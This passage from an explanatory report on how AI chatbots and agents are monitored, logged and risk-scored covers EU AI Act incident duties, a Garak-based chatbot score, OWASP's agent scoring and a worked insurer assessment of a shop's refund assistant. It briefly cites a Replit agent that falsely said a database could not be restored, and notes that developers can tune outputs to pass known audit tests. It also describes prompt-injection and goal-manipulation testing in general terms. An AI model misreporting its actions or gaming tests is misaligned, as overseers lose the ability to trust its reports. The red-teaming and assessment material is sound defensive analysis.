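| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
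| 72 | Provider | Collect and review experience from use, following a written plan | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents, investigate them and take corrective action | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |

*Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so the provider of the ranking system has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention the model version or the application text behind a score, though the score would be of little use to an investigator without them.

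Both retention periods cover only logs under the organisation's own control (Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19; European Commission, *Article 26*). If the ranking system runs on the provider's servers, the employer may have no logs to keep and would depend on the provider's, as Copilot's customers depended on Microsoft's. Microsoft keeps audit records about other companies' AI applications for 180 days, which would fall just short of the six-month requirement because six months is always at least 181 days.

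The definition of monitoring after sale in the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* requires providers to "collect and review experience" from the use of their systems, so storing records is not enough. The employer must also monitor the system, following the provider's instructions for use.

A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last category matters most for the ranking system. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the Commission's draft guidance treats discriminatory selection of job applicants as reportable.

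The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The European Commission's *Article 73* also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days for a death;
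- 15 days for other serious incidents.

Discrimination against applicants in several countries might count as a widespread infringement, which would shorten the reporting deadline from 15 days to two. The first report is allowed to be incomplete. An employer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider "immediately", which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

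### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect less than a week before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not change the text of these articles.

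The Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73, so the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. But the ranking system's provider probably has no duty to report yet, because the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on.

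In December 2026, the transparency duties therefore apply to the shop's assistant, while the ranking system's five duties probably have no practical effect. The Omnibus gave assistants on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to make generated text detectable.

The exemption has no end date for private employers. A company that first sells its ranking system in November 2027 could keep selling the same type for years without adding logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An LLM application is unlikely to stay unchanged for long, because suppliers withdraw old models, but the Omnibus does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design.

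### How the duties could reduce harm

In FAIR-CAM's terms, the logging rules support visibility, Articles 26 and 72 require monitoring, and the employer's duty to suspend a risky system is a form of event termination. The Act is weakest on recognition. It requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not set what share of faults they should detect or how often they should check.

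The loss formula from the first section shows how much this leaves undetermined. Suppose the ranking system has a fault that unfairly lowers some applicants' scores and would harm applicants at a steady rate for a year if nobody intervened. Suppose also that the logs are complete and that correcting the fault takes 30 days once someone recognises it.

| Review of the logs | Chance of recognising the fault | Share of the harm that remains |
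|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 100% |
| Once a year | 0.7 | 71% |
| Every 90 days | 0.7 | 44% |
| Every 90 days | 0.3 | 76% |

The yearly figure allows for reviews that come too late for the correction to finish within the year. Only the first row describes a clear breach of the Act, which requires some monitoring. A regulator might object to a yearly review but could not cite a fixed interval. If logs are kept for only six months, a yearly review could also find the fault when the logs no longer cover everyone it had harmed.

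Sharing reports may reduce harm more than any single employer's monitoring. If 20 employers use the same ranking system and each has a 10% chance of noticing the fault in a given month, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. That employer has to tell the provider, which can correct the system for all 20. This calculation assumes that the employers notice faults independently, but they may all miss the same fault if they rely on the same monitoring instructions from the provider.

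Reports to regulators are too slow to stop most events in progress. A provider may take up to 15 days to report, and the authority then has seven days to take measures, so official action may not come until 22 days after someone notices the problem. By then, for example, a round of hiring may be over. Reports are more useful for preventing repeat incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system that would let authorities identify harmful patterns.

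The Act also protects evidence after an incident. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The employer can still suspend the ranking system at once, because suspension stops the harm without changing the software.

### Objections to the duties

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the Omnibus changes mostly cosmetic and the delay a way for Brussels to buy time. The European Union concedes that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, and blames late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

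Most of the harmonised standards for the Act are still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies. Without a standard for logging, a provider has to guess which events a regulator will consider relevant, and may record more than it needs to as a precaution.

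Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. If the ranking system handles 100,000 applications in six months and stores 50 kilobytes for each, the logs take up about five gigabytes. Most of the cost is staff time spent deciding what to record, protecting the applicants' personal data and reviewing the results. Weakening the logging rules would therefore save little unless it also reduced the review, which is the part most likely to prevent harm.

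The Omnibus made the monitoring plan more flexible. The Commission was going to impose a common template, but now has to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. This helps companies that already have a suitable process. However, the deadline leaves providers only three months to use the guidance before the other duties start, and a voluntary template makes their plans harder for regulators to compare.

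Other critics find the duties too weak or too vague. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* argues that the threshold for a serious incident is unclear, although the whole reporting process depends on it. One provider might report a ranking system that places women slightly lower on average, while another might wait until a court finds discrimination. The Commission's guidance could settle such cases, but the final version had not been published by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. At that time, only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points, three of them provisionally.

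IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that many companies document human oversight with an organisational chart, which does not establish that anyone oversees the system. IAPP would look for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An employer could keep six months of logs without having any of these.

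The reporting deadlines have a similar gap because they start only when someone becomes aware of the incident. Salesloft took 151 days to detect the intrusion that led to the Drift thefts. A provider that took as long to notice discrimination could still meet the 15-day limit, and one that looked less carefully would have fewer incidents to report. The monitoring duties are supposed to prevent this, but there is no required detection rate, so a regulator would have to show in some other way that the monitoring was inadequate.

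The Act's narrow scope is easier to defend. While preparing the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A shop has a reason to monitor its assistant for false refunds because it loses its own money when the assistant pays them. An employer loses much less when its software unfairly rejects an applicant, and the applicant may never learn why. But this argument does not cover every harm from a support assistant. If a wrong answer causes a customer to miss a refund, the customer bears the loss and the shop may even gain.

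### California's rule for frontier developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train foundation models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury.

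SB 53 places no reporting duty on a company that only runs an application on such a model, so it covers neither the employer nor the shop. Its 15-day limit also starts at discovery, so slow detection delays the report, as it does under Article 73. The closest European equivalent is a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, for which the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025.

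### What regulators receive and what the public can read

Once the European rules apply to the ranking system, regulators will be able to see far more than the public.

| Information | Regulators | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-incident reports | Receive them from the provider | No right to read them |
| Logs | Can request them | No access |
| Monitoring plan | Can request it with the technical documentation | No access |
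| Instructions for use | Can read them | Can read them in the EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement |
| Decisions by the EU's AI Office on breaches and binding commitments | Can read them | Can read the main content and the names of the parties |

National authorities normally receive the incident reports and pass them to the Commission. Under the Omnibus, a provider reports to the AI Office instead if it or another company in its group also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for some sectors. The AI Office must publish its decisions against such companies. That duty would not cover decisions against a small software firm that built its ranking system on another company's model, because a national authority would supervise the firm.

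The instructions for use are probably the most informative public document, because the Act requires them to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. If they explain how to export every score with its reasons and the model version, an outside assessor has good evidence that the records exist, but still cannot tell whether the employer reads them.

The legal duty to keep logs is weaker evidence that a provider has usable ones. If 60% of comparable providers kept usable logs voluntarily and half of the others started because of the Act, an assessor who knew only that the Act applied could raise the estimate for any one provider from 60% to 80%. The estimate would be the same for careful and careless providers. A lack of known incidents would add little, since the reports are confidential.

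For the shop's assistant, an outsider can look only for signs of the transparency duties, namely a notice that the customer is talking to an AI and marking of the text it generates. These signs don't reveal whether the shop keeps logs or how good they are.

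## A chatbot risk score computed from outside

A regulator can ask a provider for its logs, but most people who want to judge a chatbot can only talk to it. In *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots*, Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) compute a risk score from conversations with a chatbot. They designed it for security consultants who test a client's chatbot from outside and retest it after the client makes repairs.

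### Three kinds of harm and three weights

The score has three parts, each from 0 to 10. Harm to the operator covers leaks of confidential data and loss of service. Harm to users covers misinformation and inappropriate language. Harm to others covers misuse of the chatbot against outsiders, such as writing scam messages or malware.

The tests come from Garak, the scanner that Moulton and colleagues used to price safeguards. Each set of prompts has a detector that flags failed replies, called "hits". One set contains requests for scam messages. Another contains requests for Python code, and its detector checks whether the software libraries in the reply exist.

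The researchers then weight the hits.

| Weight | Values | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of causing the fault | 1.1 if nobody provoked it, 0.77 after a simple request, 0.44 after an advanced technique such as prompt injection | An unprovoked fault can harm an innocent user, while an attacker shares the blame for a provoked one |
| Industry | High for health, low for finance and education, medium for the rest | The cost of data breaches in the industry and the amount of AI policy about it |
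| Age of users | 1.5 for under 18 and over 65, 0.5 to 0.87 for the ages between, 1.0 for a general audience | Children need more protection, and older adults are more likely to spread false information |

The difficulty weight follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity scale for software flaws, which also gives easier attacks a higher score.

For harm to others, the formula is

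**Score = 10 × min(1, w × H)**

Here w is the industry weight. To find H, the program takes each set of tests, multiplies the share of hits at each level of difficulty by the difficulty weight, and adds the results. H is the highest total from any set. The other two parts work similarly, except that misinformation takes the age weight. (The printed formulas for those parts select the lower of two sub-scores, but the text describes the higher, which makes more sense.)

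One chatbot, built on Llama 2, wrote the scam in 96% of tests with a simple request and 89% with an advanced technique. H is therefore 0.96 × 0.77 + 0.89 × 0.44, or about 1.13. The paper does not give the industry weights as numbers, but a weight of 0.256 produces the published score of 2.9 (10 × 0.256 × 1.13). The same weight reproduces four of the other five published scores for harm to others.

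The scores for harm to users do not follow from the printed formula. Llama 2 failed every complex question after a simple request and 28% of them after an advanced one. If these questions count as misinformation, even the lowest age weight would give a score of about 4.5, but the published score is 1.5. The program probably applied another weight.

### Results for a university's chatbots

Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues tested three versions of an assistant that answers questions about a university's rules. Each version retrieves passages from the official documents and passes them to a different model. The researchers ran the tests with and without "prompt protection", a standing instruction that tells the model to use the retrieved text, admit when it doesn't know an answer, and write at most three sentences.

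| Model | Prompt protection | Harm to operator | Harm to users | Harm to others | Scam tests that succeeded (simple, advanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Yes | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 96%, 89% |
| Llama 2 | No | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 92%, 84% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 0.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 62%, 88% |
| Vicuna | No | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 94%, 86% |
| Neural Chat | Yes | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 99%, 96% |
| Neural Chat | No | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 99%, 96% |

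The instruction had little effect on scams, which is unsurprising because it does not mention them. Neural Chat's scam and malware results were identical with and without the instruction. Its two scores for harm to others should therefore also be identical, but they differ, so one of them is probably a mistake.

Every score is below 4, the start of the medium band, although most requests for a scam succeeded. This is because education has a low industry weight. With a weight of 1, the same replies from Llama 2 would receive the maximum score of 10. Breach costs are a reasonable guide to what a university might lose, but someone who receives a scam message loses the same amount whether a university's or a hospital's chatbot wrote it. Readers of the score should therefore also look at the hit rates.

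The models are several years old, and current ones would probably refuse more of these requests. But the low scores result from the scoring weights, so any chatbot that wrote scams this readily would still score too low.

The researchers also propose a second score that uses averages, because the main one can hide progress. If the university stopped its chatbot from writing malware but not scams, the average would fall, but the main score would stay the same because scams already had the highest total.

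### What the scanner misses

Garak's detectors search replies for particular words or use another model to judge the replies, and both methods make mistakes. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues corrected the detector for invented libraries, which originally checked only the first import statement in a reply and would have missed an invented library on the second line. Their malware detector looks for code in the reply, so it could count harmless code as a hit. A detector that searches for a phrase from the prompt could also mistake a refusal that repeats the phrase for a scam. An assessor can catch such errors by reading a sample of the replies.

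The paper also lists no test for loss of service, although the score has a term for it. The only test it lists for harm to the operator is for model theft, in which the chatbot has to complete missing text it may have memorised. The 0.0 for Llama 2 therefore doesn't show whether a flood of requests could take the service down.

The researchers exclude faults that an outsider cannot test properly through conversation, such as poisoned training data, compromised components from suppliers, insecure plugins, and careless handling of the chatbot's output by other software. They also exclude excessive agency, where an application has more power to act than it should, because this fault does not fit a typical standalone chatbot.

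That last exclusion matters for the shop's support assistant, which can pay refunds, because its worst losses depend on what the refund tool permits. The assistant could get a low risk score for being polite, accurate and unwilling to write scams, and still pay $5,000 in false refunds.

### Two operators with the same score

The formula has no term for logging, detection or response. It counts some preventive controls, because an output filter changes the replies that Garak receives. But an operator can add complete logging and overnight investigators without changing those replies.

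Suppose two shops run the same assistant. One reviews its refunds every hour and can respond within an hour, while the other never reviews them. In the earlier example of a 72-hour run of false refunds, the first shop would bear about 45% of the maximum loss and the second would bear all of it. If the maximum loss were $5,000, the first shop would lose about $2,250. Both assistants would still receive the same score because they give the same answers.

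The score also leaves out how often attacks happen, as does the study of three safeguards. Two chatbots with the same score could therefore have very different expected losses, even if their operators responded equally fast.

An assessor might try to correct the score by multiplying it by the share of loss that remains after detection and response. The chatbot's answers reveal none of the figures needed to calculate that share, so the operator would have to supply them.

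### The grey-box stage and signed records

*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026), a later paper by the first author, proposes that operators share more. It distinguishes severity from risk. Severity is a general property of a model's behaviour, such as how easily someone can make it produce harmful text. Risk also depends on who uses the application, for what purpose, and with what data. Giving wrong medical doses is an equally severe fault in a hospital and in a video-game shop, but the risk is much higher in the hospital.

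The assessment he proposes begins with a black-box scan much like the one from 2025. In a second, grey-box stage, the operator shares its rules, user profiles, business context and known risks, but the model can remain closed. An assessor who knows that the shop requires human approval for refunds above $200 can test that rule directly, and one who has the shop's policy documents can check whether the assistant retrieved the right passage. The proposal also lists education among the sectors where failures can be especially serious, although the 2025 score gives it a low weight.

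Pinacho-Davidson also recommends that the application produce a signed report for every relevant interaction. The report would contain the retrieved sources, the components involved, the important decisions and any critical events. A digital signature is a code computed from the report with a secret key. If someone alters the report later, the signature no longer matches, and the holder of the key cannot easily deny having signed the original.

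In FAIR-CAM's terms, this would restore much of the missing visibility. An assessor could hold fifty conversations with the shop's assistant, ask for the fifty reports, and check whether each lists the documents and tools the assistant used. The reports would be far better evidence of logging than anything in the assistant's replies.

A signature shows that nobody has altered a report but not that the report is complete, so, like a hash chain, it would not have revealed the Copilot gap. A model's explanation can also be wrong from the start, as when the Replit agent claimed that nobody could restore the database.

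The proposal helps less with the rest of the chain. It calls for continuous oversight, because a new model or data source can change an application's behaviour after a test. But it sets no interval for reviewing the reports, gives no measure of how many attacks the reviewers should recognise, and leaves out response time. Both shops could produce perfect signed reports, and the one that never reads them would still lose more than twice as much. The paper reports no trial of its framework, so there is no evidence yet of what the reports would cost or whether assessors would reach better conclusions with them.

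### CVSS and faults in language models

Software security has long distinguished severity from risk. CVSS starts with a base score for the flaw itself. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, which owns the standard, warns that this score measures severity, not risk. The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* says that the base score describes the worst case on any system and that users should adjust it for current threats and their own environment.

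CVSS can account for some of what the chatbot score leaves out. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification says that the environmental adjustment can reflect security controls that reduce the consequences of an attack. Version 4.0 also added supplemental metrics for recovery and for the effort of responding to a flaw, as SecurityWeek reports, but these do not change the score. Outsiders mostly see base scores, however. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, does not publish environmental assessments because they differ for every organisation.

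Researchers have questioned whether the scale suits language models at all. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on LLMs with CVSS and three other systems. Three language models assigned the ratings, and the researchers averaged and reviewed them. Many of the factors hardly varied. The CVSS factor for where an attack comes from was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks. Eight methods for finding out whether a text was in a model's training data received only two scores, 6.8 and 8.6, depending on whether the raters considered the method difficult.

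Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate because they cannot tell the attacks apart. The low variation in scores is only moderate evidence for this, because some of the attacks may be about equally dangerous and averaging three raters pulls scores together. Their more specific objections are stronger. CVSS concentrates on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it has no obvious way to score a chatbot that misinforms its users. They also suggest counting how often an attack succeeds. The 2025 chatbot score improves on CVSS in both respects.

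Their objection about missing context still applies to it. One of the systems they tested, the OWASP Risk Rating, includes a factor for intrusion detection. (OWASP is a foundation that publishes guidance on software security.) The factor was of little use in the study because an attack described in a research paper has no particular target, so a rater can't know whether anyone would notice it. An outside assessor of a real chatbot has a particular target but still can't see how it is monitored.

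The choice of scale also affects the score. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated threats to LLM systems with both CVSS and the OWASP Risk Rating. The OWASP rating was usually higher, and six threats were critical under OWASP but none under CVSS. OWASP's system also counts loss of accountability, the inability to trace an action to a person, which depends partly on logging.

Low CVSS scores can be especially misleading for agents. *SkillVetBench* (2026), which tests add-on skills for AI agents, describes a data exposure that scores only 1.84 on CVSS. A scale designed for agents marks it as suspicious because the skill's instructions could lead the agent to send data out. *CORTEX* (2025) notes in its review of CVSS that a score can also become outdated, since vulnerabilities in AI systems can change as the systems drift.

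### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP has a separate scoring system for agents, and Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. It begins with the CVSS base score, C, and adds part of the distance between that score and 10:

**Score = [C + (10 − C) × (F/10) × t] × M**

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The value of t depends on whether attackers already use the flaw, and is normally 0.97. M is 1 if the operator's mitigations are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

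This system does count logging, through one of its ten factors, opacity, which is 0 for an agent with fully traceable actions and 1 for an agent whose actions nobody can explain afterwards. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The base score is only 2.1, but F is 6.5, so the final score is 7.1 (high). If the assistant's actions were fully traceable, F would fall to 5.5 and the final score to 6.3 (medium).

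An assessor can also score missing logs as a flaw. OWASP gives the example of several agents whose faulty records make it impossible to investigate an incident. The CVSS score is 5.3 because no data leaks and the service keeps running, but the agents' autonomy and other features raise the score to 8.3.

The formula has no separate terms for detection and response. OWASP names missing monitoring and missing emergency stops among the causes of tool misuse, but the formula can reflect them only through M, which also covers every other mitigation. An agent with complete logs gets full credit on opacity even if nobody reads them. An operator that cuts its response time from a day to an hour may see no change in its score, because M has only three values.

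M can lower a score by at most 33%. OWASP chose this limit by consensus and calls it provisional. It also warns that the scores are only a ranking, so a score one-third lower does not mean the expected loss is one-third lower.

M defaults to 1 unless the assessor can demonstrate effective, validated mitigations. An outsider can rarely do this without the operator's help, and so will usually have to set M to 1. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, sets M to 1 and states that it scores inherent risk.

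That analysis used version 0.5 of the system, which averaged the CVSS score with the agent factors instead of adding to it. One of its threats had a base score of 8.9 and a final score of 6.3, which implies that F was about 4. With the same inputs, version 0.8 gives 9.3. The threat would move from medium to critical even though neither the protocol nor anyone's controls had changed.

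## A worked external assessment of a support assistant

OWASP's default of giving no credit for unproven mitigations is reasonable for ranking threats but too crude for pricing the remaining risk. Suppose an insurer considering whether to cover the shop against false refunds hires an assessor. The assessor can open a customer account, use the support assistant and read whatever the shop publishes. The shop gives written permission for one active test, but it does not share its logs or let the assessor interview its staff. The assessor has to estimate the probability that the shop's detection and response work, then use it to calculate the expected loss.

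### Evidence available from outside

Some of the evidence comes from documents, some from the assistant's behaviour, and some from the shop's reaction when someone reports a flaw.

| Source | Evidence | Control it bears on | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Terms that state how long the shop keeps conversations | Logging | The shop keeps the text only to settle disputes |
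| Documents | A security audit certificate | Logging and response plans | The audit covered another product or an earlier version |
| Documents | A disclosure policy with a contact address | Incident response | Nobody reads the inbox |
| Documents | A report on a past incident | Detection and response | A customer found the problem, or the shop chose a flattering case |
| Behaviour | A warning in the chat | Anomaly detection | The model wrote the warning without alerting anyone |
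| Behaviour | Suspension of an account | Anomaly detection and response | The software enforces a simple limit on claims |
| Behaviour | A log that customers can export | Logging | The export copies the chat window and omits tool calls |
| Reaction | Time to reply | Incident response | An automatic acknowledgement |
| Reaction | Time to fix | Incident response | A supplier's model update happened to remove the flaw |
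| Reaction | Recurrence, or its absence | Repair and later checks | Chance, if the flaw appears only sometimes |

A privacy notice that states a 180-day retention period is good evidence that the shop stores its chats, since a false notice could bring a penalty. It is poor evidence that the shop also stores the amounts the assistant sends to the payment system, and no evidence that anyone reads these records. A report on a past incident is more useful, especially if it gives the dates of the first harm and its detection. But like the threat reports that model providers publish, it shows only that a control worked at least once.

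Warnings in the chat are hard to interpret because a language model can generate a message saying the conversation has been passed to a security team even if no such team exists. An account suspension is better evidence of monitoring because generating text alone cannot suspend an account. An exported log is useful if it contains details that the chat window does not show, such as the order record the assistant consulted. The assessor can then compare the log with known activity, as a Copilot customer could have done.

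The assessor may also report a flaw found in ordinary use, such as the assistant giving the wrong return period. The content of the first reply matters more than its speed. A message after two minutes may be automatic, whereas a question about a particular answer shows that a person has opened the conversation. Silence is harder to interpret, because a company that ignores researchers may still respond quickly to its own alarms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that the likelihood of a response to a reported flaw varies dramatically between AI companies.

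The assessor has to keep asking the question to find out when the flaw was fixed, because official status can lag behind the software, as it did with Copilot. One correct answer is not enough, but 30 in a row would be strong evidence of a fix, because an assistant that still gave the wrong period in one answer out of ten would have only about a 4% chance of such a run. The assessor should ask again some months later, because repaired flaws can return, as two of Copilot Studio's logging gaps did. A recurrence suggests that nobody checks old repairs.

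### What an agreed test can establish

None of this shows directly whether the shop would recognise a run of false refunds, so the assessor uses the permission to test. The shop chooses a short series of refund claims that its monitoring should catch, and both sides agree to use dummy orders so that no money moves. The assessor submits the claims from a customer account and waits two days for someone at the shop to get in touch about them.

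If nobody notices the test, the assessor tells the shop privately and stops. Trying variations until one went unnoticed would show thieves how to avoid detection, and the insurer does not need that information to price the risk.

Before the test, the assessor puts the probability that the shop's detection and response work at 40% (the prior). Suppose the shop then contacts the customer with probability 60% if they work and 5% if they do not. The first figure is below 100% because a shop with working controls might block the claims without writing to the customer, and the second is above zero because an employee might happen to open the right conversation.

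The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, here 0.6/0.05, or 12. It updates the odds, which are the probability that the controls work divided by the probability that they do not:

**Odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The odds before the test are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Contact multiplies them by 12, which gives odds of 8 and a probability of 8/9, or 89%. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.95, or 0.42, and lowers the probability from 40% to 22%.

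The insurer needs a loss, not a probability. If working controls leave 45% of the maximum loss, as hourly reviews and one-hour responses did in the earlier example, and absent controls leave all of it, then

**Expected share of the loss = 0.45p + (1 − p)**

where p is the probability that the controls work.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the controls work | Expected share of the loss |
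|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 40% | 78% |
| Certificate | 1.6 | 52% | 72% |
| Contact within two days | 12 | 89% | 51% |
| Silence for two days | 0.42 | 22% | 88% |

Contact is therefore strong evidence, while silence is fairly weak evidence. Unfortunately, nearly three in four such tests would end in silence, because the chance of contact is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 27%.

The assessor's prior affects the result more after silence than after contact. An assessor who starts at 20% ends at 10% after silence and 75% after contact, while one who starts at 60% ends at 39% and 95%. Assessors should therefore publish the prior with the result, so that an insurer who disagrees with the prior can redo the calculation.

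The 51% is probably too optimistic, because a shop that takes a day and a half to notice the claims also passes a two-day test. If "working" means only a daily review and a twelve-hour response, which leave about 63% of the loss, the expected share of the loss that remains after contact is 67%. The timing of the contact helps an assessor choose between these figures. An email within an hour is good evidence of a fast review, but one after 30 hours is ambiguous, since the shop may have blocked the claims at once and written to the customer the next day.

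### What a certificate adds

A certificate with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 raises the estimate only from 40% to 52%. The ratio would be 1.6 if, for example, 80% of shops with working controls and 50% of those without them held the certificate. Documents tend to have low ratios because a company can write a policy or pass an audit without catching any false refunds. Salesloft passed Zscaler's security questionnaire before thieves used Drift's tokens.

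The assessor cannot tell from that ratio alone how much a missing certificate should lower the estimate. If 80% of the good shops and 50% of the others held one, its absence would lower the estimate to 21%. If only 32% and 20% did, the ratio for having one would still be 1.6, but its absence would lower the estimate only to 36%. The second case is more realistic for a certificate that few small shops apply for.

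Several documents together can also look more convincing than they are. If a certificate, a retention notice and a disclosure policy were independent and each had a ratio of 1.6, together they would raise the estimate to 73%. But if one compliance officer wrote the notice and the policy to pass the audit, the three documents are little better than one, and the estimate should stay closer to 52%.

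Assessors can also disagree about what the same documents show. In *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026), two assessors checked 90 ratings of security controls, 30 for each of three invented organisations, against the evidence each organisation supplied. They disagreed on 25 of the ratings, an agreement rate of 72.2%, even though they had internal evidence that an outsider would not get. Bhaladhare also warns that self-reported compliance may not reflect actual practice. The study could not measure that gap, because invented organisations have no actual practice to compare with their documents.

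### What stays hidden

An outside assessor cannot tell whether staff review a complete log every hour or never read it, unless a review leads to some visible action. Staffing is just as hard to see. Hearing from staff on a Tuesday afternoon shows that someone was working then, but the shop may have nobody on duty on Saturday night.

If the assistant replies that it can't process a claim, an outsider cannot easily tell whether a separate moderation system caught the input, the model itself declined, or the user interface cut off the reply, as Longpre and colleagues point out. The residual risk depends on which of these happened. If the moderation system caught the claim, it may also have alerted an employee, who can look for other claims by the same person. If the model declined, the shop may have no record that anything unusual happened, and the next attempt may succeed.

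Customers can't see some monitoring because it works across many customers at once. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether one document dominates the search results in otherwise unrelated sessions, which can mean that an attacker designed it to attract queries. They also recommend measuring how much each prompt differs in meaning from normal ones. A customer sees only the sessions in its own account and doesn't receive these scores.

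### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known objection to this kind of assessment. It compares black-box access with two fuller kinds. White-box access covers the model itself, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system's development and deployment, such as its documentation, training data and internal test results. The grey-box stage that Pinacho-Davidson proposes, in which the operator shares its rules and business context, is mostly outside-the-box access.

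They argue that an AI system accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and the results depend on those guesses. Tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out. Auditors also can't examine components such as input and output filters separately, which makes the causes of failures hard to trace. The model's own explanations don't solve this, because they often don't match the process that produced its answers. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

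Casper and colleagues use sycophancy as an example. From outside, an auditor can only collect answers and look for signs that the model panders to users' politics. With white-box access, the auditor could check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it does not, that is much better evidence than the answers alone that the model won't treat them differently.

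Their argument is convincing for models, but it applies differently to monitoring and response. Outside-the-box access would help the insurer's assessor a great deal, but white-box access would help very little, because the model's weights contain no information about who reads the alerts. One harmful answer proves that a model has a fault, while a hundred good answers prove little. The reverse is true of monitoring, where one well-aimed reaction is strong evidence that the control exists and the absence of one proves little.

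A small amount of extra access can therefore be more informative than further tests. If the assessor repeated a silent test and the second result were independent of the first, another silence would lower the estimate from 22% to 11%. But a shop that never writes to customers about blocked claims will be silent every time, so the second test may add almost nothing. The assessor could instead ask for the shop's records of the test. Suppose that 70% of silent shops with working controls could quickly produce a dated note by the employee who reviewed the claims, and that only 5% of those without working controls could. Such a note has a likelihood ratio of 14 and would raise the estimate from 22% to 80%. Failure to produce one would lower it to 8%.

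Operators often resist sharing more because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to limit this risk, including remote access that does not let auditors copy the model, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality contracts like those in financial auditing. The shop would hardly need these safeguards for this request, since the note concerns the assessor's own conversation and contains no other customer's data.

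*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. A document may describe an older or planned version. With black-box access, auditors can also repeat their questions easily, use the same method on any model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper goes too far in treating the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since an operator may recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently. But its main point applies to the shop, where a silent test could reveal a gap that a certificate would not show.

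Casper and colleagues also conclude that readers need to know what access the auditors had. "An independent assessor found no problems" could describe a month in the shop's control room or an afternoon with its chatbot. The insurer should at least know that this assessor used one account, ran one test and saw no logs.

### Breach prediction from visible network data

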